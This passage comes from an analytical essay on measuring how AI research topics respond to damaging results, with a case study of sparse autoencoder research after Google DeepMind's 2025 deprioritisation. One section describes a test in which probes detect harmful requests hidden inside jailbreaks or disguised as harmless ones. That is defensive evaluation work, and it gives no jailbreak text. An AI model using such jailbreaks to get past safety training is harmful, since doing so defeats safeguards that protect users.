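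Fast-growing AI topics often slow down. Offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded data, met the early-warning criteria of *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2022, but it never exceeded 1.6 times its 2022 count. The five conferences grew much faster than that, so its share in 2025 was at least 29% lower than in 2022. The paper doesn't connect this decline with any damaging result.

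Du and colleagues report a much more dramatic pattern, in which the median topic takes eight months to reach its highest share and then loses half of it in one month. Much of that drop may be noise, since they included topics with as few as 15 papers. If a topic has a steady average of two papers a month, there is about a two-in-three chance that its best month in a 20-month period will have five or more. After a five-paper month, there is about a two-in-three chance that the next month will have two or fewer. The topic would seem to have collapsed even though its underlying average had not changed. An analyst who measures a fall from the highest month before a damaging result will make the same mistake, so the baseline should be an average over a year or two.

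### More papers per person

The best evidence on AI and research output comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. The study counted authors as adopters of language models from their first paper whose abstract had word patterns typical of AI writing. Compared with similar authors who hadn't adopted language models, adopters increased their output by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8% on the social science server SSRN.

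The study left out the core AI subfields to avoid confusing adoption with the growth of AI research, so these figures don't measure what happened in alignment. They may also overstate the tools' effect, because the detector can flag an author only when the author posts a paper, and so tends to date adoption to a productive period. But the data end before reasoning models and research agents arrived, and Kusumegi and colleagues expect later effects to be much larger. Boboris describes a sharp rise in submissions per author across preprint servers.

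Even a 36% increase in papers per researcher would be enough to hide a substantial response. If a topic loses a quarter of its researchers and the rest each write 36% more papers, its paper count is 0.75 × 1.36 = 1.02 times what it was.

A comparison topic removes this problem only if its authors benefit from AI as much as those in the affected topic. On arXiv, Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that output rose 43.0% for adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions and 23.7% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. In the extreme case where one topic had only authors from the first group, another had only authors from the second, and everyone adopted AI, the second topic would end up 13.5% below the first even without a damaging result. That gap is about as large as the average fall in citations Clark and colleagues found after failed replications.

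AI agents also shorten the delay between a decision and a paper. Avasthi describes researchers who get from a question to a result in days instead of months because their agents run analyses overnight. In the earlier invented example, projects took 3 to 12 months, and paper counts were halfway through their fall after 7.5 months. If projects took 1 to 4 months, paper counts would be halfway through their fall after 2.5 months. A field could therefore seem to respond three times as fast in 2026 as it did in 2023, even if researchers changed their minds no faster.

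Counting distinct authors helps only partly, because more productive people are also more likely to appear in any given year. If each author's papers arrive at random and the average rises from 1 to 1.36 a year, the chance that an author publishes at least once in a given year rises from 63% to 74%. The number of visible authors therefore grows by about 18% even though no one has joined the field. Author counts also leave out the computing power that agents use, which is part of research effort, so measuring total effort also requires spending or computing records.

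Citations have similar problems. Adopters in the Kusumegi study cited work that was on average 0.379 years (about four and a half months) younger, so older papers may lose citations even if no one has found fault with them. Some references are also invented. A study found nearly 150,000 of these in preprints posted to four servers in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*.

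### Changes in preprint rules

arXiv responded to the flood of papers by changing its rules four times in a year. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced the first change, and Gault (2026) describes the rest.

| Date | New rule | Possible effect on a topic's monthly count |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science reviews and position papers need prior acceptance at a peer-reviewed journal or conference | Some disappear and others arrive months later |
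| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author; an academic email address is no longer enough | Newcomers' first papers arrive later |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit low-quality AI-generated work face a one-year ban | Some frequent submitters disappear |
| October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration | Prolific submitters spread their papers over more months |

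The October 2025 rule is especially a problem for studies of SAEs because it came seven months after Google DeepMind's post, when paper counts should still have been changing in response. If a tenth of the topic's preprints had been reviews and position papers, the rule could have lowered the count by up to 10%. The earlier count may also have been too high, since The Decoder reports that many such papers were AI-generated. Leaving reviews and position papers out of the entire series avoids both problems.

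The limit on submissions didn't stop the total from growing. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives a record 42,152 submissions for October, 4% more than in September, though both months had 22 weekdays. A small topic could still be affected if one or two people submit most of its papers. Avasthi notes that rejected submissions count towards the limit, so a group that finishes several papers for one deadline may have to divide them among its members or wait.

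Gault also reports that researchers have posted more "salami" papers on arXiv, dividing one study into several articles. An analyst can reduce the influence of these papers by counting them as one project when they have nearly the same authors and data and were posted within a few months of each other.

### Comparing the topic with another one

Difference-in-differences uses the growth of an unaffected topic to estimate how the affected one would have grown. Here is an invented example, with average monthly papers in the year before a damaging result and in a later year, after the publication delay:

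| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected topic | 20 | 24 | 20% |
| Comparison topic | 20 | 32 | 60% |

If the affected topic had also grown by 60%, it would have reached 32 papers a month. It grew to only 24, which is 25% below expectation (24/32 = 0.75).

It is better to compare growth rates than numbers of papers, because topics differ in size. Suppose the comparison topic had grown from 40 to 64. Its growth rate would still be 60%, which gives the same expected count of 32. Adding its 24 extra papers to the affected topic would instead give 44, which makes little sense for a topic half the size. With logarithms, the effect is

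ln(24/20) − ln(32/20) = ln 0.75 ≈ −0.29.

The estimate is fairly uncertain even with a year of data on each side. The four yearly totals are 240, 288, 240 and 384 papers. If papers arrive independently, the variance of the effect is roughly the sum of one divided by each total, which is 0.0144, so the standard error is 0.12. The 95% interval runs from a 41% fall to a 5% fall. If the variance of the counts is twice their mean, the interval widens to run from a 46% fall to a 5% rise.

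*Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021) sets out the two main assumptions behind this method, no anticipation and parallel trends. Parallel trends means that the two topics would have changed at the same rate without the damaging result. An analyst can check whether the topics grew at similar rates before the result, but not whether they would have done so afterward without it.

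The estimated effect can depend heavily on which comparison is used. In the five-conference dataset, mechanistic interpretability went from 13 papers in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Scaling laws, the study of how performance depends on the size of models and their training data, went from 10 to 19 to 63. If mechanistic interpretability had grown as fast as scaling laws in 2025, it would have reached about 90 papers, so the actual count was 12% above expectation. The conferences as a whole grew by only 38% that year, which gives an expected count of 37 and puts the actual count 169% above it. Scaling laws looks like the better match because the two topics had grown at similar rates up to 2024, but the paper lists it in a table of topics that grew unusually fast in 2025, so an analyst who picked it from that table would be choosing a comparison by its outcome. Analysts should choose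 the comparison using only data from before the event.

### Seeing whether the topics moved together

An event-study plot shows the gap between the topics in each period instead of giving a single before-and-after figure. The model is

ln E(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + λₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵢₜₖ.

Here *yᵢₜ* is the number of papers on topic *i* in period *t*, αᵢ is the topic's usual size, and λₜ is whatever raised or lowered every topic in that period. *Dᵢₜₖ* is 1 for the affected topic when it is *k* periods from the event, and 0 otherwise. The analyst sets δₖ to zero in one period before the event and plots the other values.

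Before the event, the points should scatter around zero. Afterwards they should stay there for a few months and then fall, because publications lag behind changes in research effort. A sharp drop in the month of the event would suggest a confound, such as a new submission rule, because abandoning a project almost never lowers the paper count within weeks.

A flat line before the event is reassuring only if each topic has many papers. With 60 papers a quarter in each topic, a single point at zero effect has a 95% interval of about −40% to +66%, so the plot could look flat while the topics were drifting apart by several per cent a quarter.

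Matching on earlier growth also helps with topics that attract criticism at their peak. Clancy describes a study of retractions that paired each retracted paper with others in its field whose citations had followed a similar course. Here, the comparison would be with other topics that had recently surged to about the same size but had no damaging result. There may be only two or three such topics, and someone would have to check that criticism hadn't damaged them too.

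### When researchers move into the comparison topic

Researchers who leave a topic are likely to move to the most similar one, and using that topic as the comparison then exaggerates the effect. Suppose that both topics in the invented example would have grown from 20 papers a month to 28, but after the damaging result researchers write four fewer papers a month on the affected topic and four more on the comparison topic. The counts become 24 and 32, the same as in the original example. The affected topic is 14% below its counterfactual of 28, but the comparison gives 25% because it counts the movement twice.

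*Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) describes the same problem with factories. If a new factory attracts workers from neighbouring areas, employment falls there, and comparing those areas with the one that got the factory makes the gain look too large. A triple-difference design adds another comparison, such as comparing the gap between two topics at safety organisations with the gap at other institutions. *Three's a crowd* (2026) shows that spillovers also bias such designs, and its proposed correction needs some comparison units that the spillovers didn't reach.

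Author records allow a partial correction. In the invented example, the analyst could find and remove the four monthly papers by people who had moved from the affected topic. That leaves 28, which gives the right answer. In practice some people change subject every year, so the analyst should remove only the moves above the usual rate. Newcomers are harder to correct for, because someone who would have chosen the affected topic but started on the comparison topic after hearing about the damaging result has no earlier papers to show the change.

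A more distant comparison topic receives fewer of the people who leave the affected topic, but other events are less likely to affect both topics in the same way. For example, a new open-weight model, which anyone can download and inspect, gives people who study SAEs or linear probes something new to work on, but does little for someone working on the mathematical theory of agents. Using one close topic and one distant topic and reporting both estimates is better than relying on either alone. If the estimates differ by a lot, it may not be possible to measure the effect well.

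### Building a comparison from several topics

Often no single topic resembles the affected one. Synthetic control instead compares it with a weighted average of several topics. The weights add up to one and are chosen so that the average matches the affected topic as closely as possible before the event. Suppose the affected topic had 20 papers a month, topic A had 10 and topic B had 40. Weights of two-thirds and one-third give (2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 40) = 20. If A later rises to 15 and B to 66, the weighted average rises to 32. A real analysis has to match the affected topic's numbers over many months, because countless combinations can match a single number.

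The synthetic control method can worsen the bias from spillovers. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (Cao and Dowd, 2019) re-examined a well-known study of California's 1989 cigarette tax. That study had already excluded 12 states and used the other 38 for comparison, but it gave a lot of weight to Nevada, which borders California. Californians who bought cigarettes in Nevada would have raised sales there and made the fall in California look larger. When Cao and Dowd allowed for spillovers, they estimated a smaller effect in each of the first four years.

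Linear probes might receive a large weight in a synthetic control for SAE research because the two topics are similar, but SAE researchers could also easily move to linear probes. Excluding every topic they are likely to move to can leave only poor matches. Cao and Dowd instead list the units that may have received spillovers and estimate those effects together with the main one. This method requires a correct list and a reasonably long data series from before the event, which few alignment topics have.

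### Testing the method where nothing happened

A placebo test applies the same analysis to cases where there should be no effect. The analyst can pretend that the damaging result appeared on various earlier dates, called placebo dates, using only data from before the real event. If effort falls by 25% after a quarter of the placebo dates, a similar fall after the real event is weak evidence that the result caused it.

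In a placebo test, the analyst pretends that each comparison topic had a damaging result on the date of the real one, then compares the changes in effort. With 19 placebo topics, the affected topic would have a one-in-twenty chance of showing the largest fall even if the result had no effect. With four, the chance is one in five, so the test can't provide strong evidence however large the fall is. The placebo topics should be similar in size to the affected one, because small topics have larger random swings and would make almost any fall look ordinary. They should also exclude topics that researchers are likely to move to, because the result affects those topics too.

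Passing the placebo-date and placebo-topic tests doesn't rule out a confound that affected only one topic on the real date. For example, if a funder had ended a programme on SAEs in March 2025 for unrelated reasons, neither test would have detected it.

### Asking the people who moved

Interviews can reveal things that counts can't, such as when a team first heard of a problem, which of several results it found convincing, and whether it had already planned to leave. They can also uncover projects that people abandoned before writing anything.

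Stated reasons are still a poor measure of cause. Researchers are supposed to follow evidence, so someone who left because a grant ended or a newer topic looked more exciting may emphasise the damaging result, which exaggerates its effect. Hindsight can bias answers the other way, because people who now think a method was flawed may remember doubting it earlier than they did. Teams also rarely rank the reasons they publish, so an outsider can't tell how much of Google DeepMind's pivot came from disappointing progress and how much from more capable models.

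The analyst can ask people directly, "If the result had been positive, what would you be working on now?" If 8 of 20 people who left say they would have left within the year anyway, a rough estimate is that the result caused 12 of the departures. The analyst should also ask people who stayed and newcomers, since the result may have discouraged someone from starting. Dated records, such as project proposals and code repository histories, are a good check on people's memories.

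Regular surveys would be better still. If researchers reported every six months what they expected to work on next, an analyst could compare their plans from before a damaging result with what they did afterwards. Researchers would have stated those plans before they had any reason to justify a move, except for insiders who already knew about the result.

### A protocol for a future case

An analyst should write down and publish the following plan before looking at any data from after the damaging result:

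1. **Event.** Name the result, its publication date and the earliest date on which anyone is likely to have known about it. List related negative results from the previous year, and decide whether to measure one result or the whole group.
2. **Topic.** Write a definition that separates papers using or extending the method from papers criticising it. Leave out reviews and position papers, and use the same classifier for the whole period.
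3. **Indicators.** Make the quarterly number of distinct authors the main measure. Report papers, papers per author and forum posts alongside it.
4. **Comparison.** Choose topics by their size and growth over at least two years before the event. Include one close topic and one distant one, and list the places where people who leave are likely to go.
5. **Timing.** End the baseline before insiders knew. State when the response should begin and finish, given how long projects now take, and set a date for the final analysis.
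6. **Confounds.** Keep a dated list of model releases, grant programmes, team closures and changes in preprint rules. Say in advance which of them would make the estimate unusable.
7. **Sample size.** Calculate the smallest fall that the data could detect. If only a collapse would be visible, say so before starting.
8. **Placebos.** Run the placebo dates first, and change the method if it finds effects where there were none. Run the placebo topics together with the main analysis.
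9. **Interviews.** Choose people from the author lists, including some who stayed, and interview them before they see the estimates.
10. **Reporting.** Publish the raw counts, every comparison in the plan and the uncertainty, even if there is no detectable effect.

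## What happened after the negative results on sparse autoencoders?

In March 2025, five months after the first of the negative results it cited, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had become a lower priority. Forum posts about SAEs also became much rarer, but that decline began about six months before the announcement. Researchers kept publishing studies of SAEs, and a survey from October 2026 includes more from 2026 than from any earlier year. Researchers disagree about whether the field gave up on the method too readily or should have done so sooner.

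### Early success and early doubts

SAEs became popular in the autumn of 2023, after two teams, one of them at Anthropic, used them on small language models and found features that people could recognise, such as ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic then trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4. Anthropic also turned up Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and briefly released the resulting model, which talked constantly about the bridge. In July 2024 Google DeepMind began sharing SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, so researchers elsewhere no longer had to train their own.

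Some people doubted SAEs almost from the start. A LessWrong post in February 2024 raised the question of whether SAEs find "true features". The next month, another post reported that SAEs had found only 9 of 180 features describing the board in OthelloGPT, a small model trained on the game Othello. Board games are useful for such tests because researchers know what the model has to keep track of. In August 2024 Lewis Smith, later the first author of Google DeepMind's negative results, published a critical essay that received more points than any other SAE post that quarter.

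Posting about SAEs also peaked that quarter, so these doubts did not immediately discourage people. By December 2024 the doubts had reached the main conferences. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, an invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop, Nanda (2024) assessed both the evidence for the method and its biggest problems.

### Four negative results in six months

Most early doubts were about whether SAE features match the concepts a model uses. The results the DeepMind team later cited addressed the more practical question of whether SAEs do anything useful better than simpler methods.

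The first negative result came out in October 2024, from Farrell, Lau and Conmy, who tried to make a language model forget selected knowledge by suppressing sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. In January 2025 Wu and colleagues published the AxBench comparison, in which simple baselines beat SAEs at steering a model's behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, describes the results across several topics as mixed.

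Kantamneni and colleagues followed in February with a study of probing. SAE probes that combined information from a whole text seemed to outperform ordinary probes, but the advantage shrank once the researchers gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information too.

Google DeepMind published its own test on 26 March. The team chose the task of detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, because people outside interpretability cared about it and the team thought SAEs might have an advantage there. A harmful request still counted as harmful if the prompt contained a jailbreak, text designed to get past a model's safety training.

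Smith and colleagues trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained one of four jailbreaks. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking how many words a dangerous-looking text contained. The hard test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with two jailbreaks and two disguises that were not in the training prompts.

The team compared linear probes, which could use every number in the model's activations, with sparse probes, which could use only one or a few SAE features. They expected this restriction to help because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

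The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the hard set. Sparse probes with a single feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features they fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team then gave the SAEs extra training on chat data, in case they had never learned the relevant features, but this closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did significantly worse on the hard set, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the information useful to the probes.

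This one test is limited evidence against SAEs. They had helped the team notice formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts, and the team removed those differences before the comparison. Otherwise, the linear probes might have learned to detect the formatting, though the team thought it could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs. The team also couldn't tell why the SAEs did worse. They might have missed a concept that the model uses, or the model might have no single concept of harmful intent.

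### When did the DeepMind team move?

The March post is the best single date for the team's move, because it is the earliest public record of the lower priority. The lag still depends on which event starts the clock and on which announcement counts as the response:

| Event date | Months until the team lowered the priority of SAEs (March 2025) | Months until it announced a wider change of strategy (November 2025) |
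|---|---|---|
| October 2024: unlearning results | 5 | 13 |
| December 2024: Nanda's talk | 3 | 11 |
| January 2025: steering results | 2 | 10 |
| February 2025: probing results | 1 | 9 |
| March 2025: the team's own results | 0 | 8 |

The delay of zero months is uninformative because the team published its result and its decision together. The delays of one to five months after the other groups' results are more useful, because the team named those results among its reasons and did not think its own result was enough to justify a pivot. A response within one to five months is fast by the rough standard suggested earlier.

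The true lag could be longer, because Arthur Conmy, a member of the team, co-wrote the unlearning paper and so knew its results before October. It could also be shorter, because the team must have made its decision some time before it published.

The team may have started responding before it had any results of its own. Smith and colleagues say they ran the project because they had put a lot of energy into SAEs without a good way to tell how well they worked. The decision to spend researcher time on that question was already a small change of direction, and there is no public record of when the team made it.

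The eight months to November are a poor measure of how quickly the team responded to the SAE results, because the change it announced then was much broader. The team gave three reasons for the change: rapid AI progress, lessons from the field's record, and the promise of the new approach, which it now called its strongest argument.

That announcement did use SAEs as a case study in wasted time. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and wrote that it had learned little about whether they could make any activation interpretable in the first six months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper. It blamed its choice of measurements. Researchers had competed to make SAEs rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features, but nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be before it was useful.

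Dating the move by the team's releases would give a very different answer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper dated 16 September 2025, presents a new collection of SAEs and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. All six authors had also signed the March post. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the release on 19 December, nearly nine months after lowering the priority of SAEs and less than three weeks after the wider change of strategy.

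Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. Google released Gemma 3 only in March 2025, so most of the work probably took place after the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

The release doesn't contradict the March post, though. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind repeats that the team had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, and hopes that the new ones will be useful to other people. The team had stopped trying to work out how to make SAEs much better but was still willing to produce them. Its effort on SAEs might not have fallen at all in 2025 if measured in computing power. The researcher time spent on them probably did fall, but the team has not published those figures.

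### What did everyone else do?

Forum posts about SAEs fell after March 2025, while published studies increased. Neither trend is good evidence of what the negative results caused.

LessWrong posts on sparse autoencoders fell from 105 in the year up to March 2025 to 31 in the next, but the decline was well under way before the DeepMind post. The unlearning results came out near the start of the decline, so they could have contributed. So could the doubts people had been raising since early 2024, or the fact that many of the easy first projects were done.

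The posts that did well in the later period suggest a partial change of subject. Nine of the 31 scored at least 30 points, and the highest-scoring, from June 2025, was about comparing a chat model with its base model. Another was about training SAEs on the differences between two models' activations. The DeepMind team had said it would explore model comparison, among other directions, instead of fundamental SAE research. A third post, with 100 points in March 2026, describes letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs. If AI agents take over some of this work, fundamental SAE research could continue with fewer people, and a count of researchers would exaggerate the decline.

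Conference counts seem to show the opposite. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* reports that the number of mechanistic interpretability papers at the five conferences rose 3.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, and that their share of all papers rose from 0.19% to 0.51%. Someone could cite this as evidence that the field had ignored the negative results.

The 2025 count is almost no evidence of whether the March post changed what researchers worked on. Four of the five conferences had submission deadlines before the post. The NeurIPS deadline was seven weeks after it, in mid-May, which was too soon for many people to drop one project and finish another. The count therefore mostly records work researchers had already done when the post appeared. It also covers much more than SAEs.

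The best dated count of SAE studies comes from Lamsiyah and colleagues. They searched for work on language models, with some extensions to speech and images, up to 12 October 2026. One study in their survey dates from 2023. The other 137 are as follows:

| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 12 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for studying features | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Design of SAEs | 5 | 12 | 10 |
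| Circuits and reasoning | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Text analysis | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Speech and multimodal | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 18 | 53 | 66 |

The survey warns that this is a profile of the studies it selected, not a growth curve. It dates each study by the version it cites, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025, such as OpenAI's June 2024 paper on training very large SAEs, counts under 2025. Some of the 2025 studies, and perhaps a few of the 2026 ones, therefore describe work finished before the negative results.

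Still, the table is hard to reconcile with a collapse. The survey's references include at least nine ICLR 2026 papers with sparse autoencoders in the title. That conference's deadline was in late September 2025, six months after the DeepMind post, so the researchers had plenty of time to hear the news and still chose to submit. Many of them had probably started before the post, which fits the earlier assumption that a typical project takes 3 to 12 months. ACL and ICML had even later deadlines for 2026 and also published SAE papers that year.

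A smaller response could easily have occurred without showing up in these numbers. At face value, 66 studies by 12 October is a rate of about 85 a year, or 60% more than in 2025. But arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew sixfold over two years, or about 2.5-fold a year. If the survey's figures were a fair sample, the share of AI research that uses SAEs would have fallen by about a third in a year. They probably aren't a fair sample, and the method could have lost share for other reasons. The calculation shows only that a rising count is compatible with a substantial loss of interest.

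Most of the increase also came from one area. Speech and multimodal studies rose from 1 to 11, while all the others combined rose only from 52 to 55, though part of 2026 is still to come. People who apply SAEs to images or audio may have been less affected by bad results on text, or they may just have started later.

Studies of how to design better SAEs fell from 23% of the total in 2025 to 15% in 2026. The drop is consistent with researchers adopting the DeepMind team's view that improving SAEs was a poor use of time. But with 12 studies in one year and 10 in the other, the difference could easily be chance.

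Anthropic also kept working on SAEs. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes early work from the company's fellowship programme on a new kind of SAE that averages over a turn of conversation, and describes SAEs as a valuable tool.

The opposite trends may come from different groups of people. Full-time safety researchers who read LessWrong would have heard about the negative results quickly, in some cases before publication. The outsiders behind most of the growth in conference papers may have taken up SAEs only after the tools became easy to download, around when some early enthusiasts were losing interest. Or, as suggested earlier, the same people may have switched from posting to submitting to conferences.

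No published monthly series of SAE preprints seems to cover the period before and after March 2025, so nobody can say whether or when growth slowed. Existing counts also don't separate papers that build on SAEs from papers that criticise them, and there is no reliable record of how many people worked on SAEs before and after the results.

### More bad news in 2026

Later results make the response to the 2025 ones even harder to isolate. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues questioned the evidence that SAEs had ever worked. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known features, so they could check whether an SAE had found the right ones. In their more realistic setting, each of the four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

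The researchers then trained SAEs on real language models but held part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones on the standard tests of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72). They did slightly better on a test of editing specific facts (0.73 against 0.72).

If an SAE that has hardly learned any features can pass these tests, passing them is not good evidence that SAEs find a model's real concepts. "Random" is slightly too strong a word for one of the three restricted versions. It kept each feature's direction close to a random starting point but let it tilt by up to 37 degrees, which leaves some room for learning.

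SAEs also continued to do badly in practical comparisons. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark in which researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. Steering with directions taken straight from the model's activations scored 84.5, and steering with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the difference.

A third criticism is that SAEs may be unnecessary. Researchers turned to SAEs because a network's neurons, the individual units that make up its layers, seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that descriptions of a model's computations can be as sparse using neurons as they are using SAE features. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company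 Goodfire, that the field had misread its most famous examples of neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November.

Anthropic published similar work two weeks later. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAEs had in Google DeepMind's test, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons are also already part of the model, whereas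 an SAE has to be trained.

This return to neurons should not count as a 20-month delay in responding to the DeepMind post. The 2025 results showed that SAEs lose to simple baselines on particular tasks. The neuron papers dispute the reason for having SAEs at all, and someone could have written them even if SAEs had won every comparison. Disappointment with SAEs may have made researchers more willing to look at neurons again, but these papers don't show that it did. If the papers persuade people, they will be a new damaging result with its own event date in late 2026, and it is too early to look for the response.

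In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap still listed SAEs and similar learned features first among the things that most interpretability tools rely on, and wrote that few tools use neurons. A lot of people were still using SAEs, whatever had happened to research on improving them.

### Did the field overreact?

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso argues that interest in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fell. People had started telling Garriga-Alonso that SAEs don't work and that it would be better to study something else. The essay identifies the DeepMind post as the apparent turning point, but also mentions other causes. One research group had already given up on SAEs for theoretical reasons, and another had found that the usual method of labelling SAE features seemed to work just as well on untrained models.

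The case for continuing to work on SAEs is that they work to some extent and have obvious room for improvement. They still explain only about 80% of the variation in a model's activations, but many of their features are interpretable. Researchers can also account for what the SAE misses by adding an "error" term to their analysis. If that term matters for the behaviour they are studying, they know the SAE has missed something important. Garriga-Alonso suggests a long list of engineering ideas, and thinks understanding a model completely will require finding its concepts somehow.

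The concern is reasonable, because researchers who abandon a method after its first failures may never learn whether those failures were fixable. Smith and colleagues themselves thought it extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones.

The evidence doesn't fully support "overcorrection" as a description of what happened, though. The essay relies on conversations, which are good evidence that opinions changed but weak evidence about what people worked on. It also describes the DeepMind team as stopping work on SAEs, which overstates what the team wrote. Meanwhile, the number of published studies went up. Later comparisons mostly agreed with the earlier ones, so people who stopped expecting SAEs to beat probes and direct steering don't seem to have been wrong.

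Dan Hendrycks made nearly the opposite complaint in a comment on the DeepMind team's November 2025 announcement. He thanked Neel Nanda for writing it, since most people change direction quietly, but thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, which is why he left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety. He thought the method had dominated for so long partly because the community deferred to a few admired researchers.

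The DeepMind team's account gives this view some support. The team thinks it would have learned faster if it had tested SAEs on practical tasks from the beginning. Linear probes were already a standard method, and the harmful-intent test needed only several thousand prompts. Garriga-Alonso also attributes much of SAEs' popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers he mentored. If that is right, many people were relying on one person's judgement, and more of them might have run such tests if he had been less enthusiastic.

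But Hendrycks's scepticism covered mechanistic interpretability as a whole. A general prediction that an approach will disappoint gives other researchers less reason to stop than a result showing that a particular method loses to a particular baseline. Predictions that came true are also easier to remember. A fairer test of whether the field was slow would start when good SAEs for capable open models became widely available. Google DeepMind began sharing its Gemma 2 SAEs in July 2024. The unlearning results came out three months later, and the team changed its priorities after eight months, which doesn't look slow for a field in which a single project can take most of a year.

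### From known concepts to unknown ones

A third possibility is that researchers kept using SAEs but for different purposes. In June 2025 Peng and colleagues published *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A researcher who wants to detect harmful requests can label some examples and train a probe. But if she wants to find concepts a model learned in training that nobody thought to look for, she has nothing to label, and an SAE can suggest candidates.

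Unlearning, steering and detecting harmful intent all start from a concept the researcher has chosen, which may explain why negative results on these tasks are compatible with the continued use of SAEs. In November 2025, the DeepMind team similarly described SAEs as powerful for discovery but a poor choice when there is a clear thing to study. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend starting with a well-tuned probe for a known target, and see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want a reusable set of features to explore. McDougall and colleagues said they produced Gemma Scope 2 because of a surge of work using SAEs to study models' inner workings.

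It is less clear whether the field as a whole has followed this advice. The 2026 studies in the survey include several on detecting false statements, controlling refusals and removing knowledge, all of which involve known concepts. Discovery isn't a new use for SAEs either, since the 2023 papers became famous for finding features that nobody had specified. Attempts to outperform probes at detecting known concepts came later. Some researchers may therefore have returned to the original use of SAEs, while others carried on as before.

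This is the one explanation that someone could check fairly easily with existing data. The survey has a public register that records what each study did with its SAEs, such as describing a model's features, predicting an outcome or editing behaviour. An analyst could go through the 138 studies, mark whether the researchers chose the concept in advance, and replace each publication date with the date of the first preprint. If the proportion that set out to find unknown concepts rose after early 2025, the negative results may have changed how people use SAEs without reducing the number who use them.
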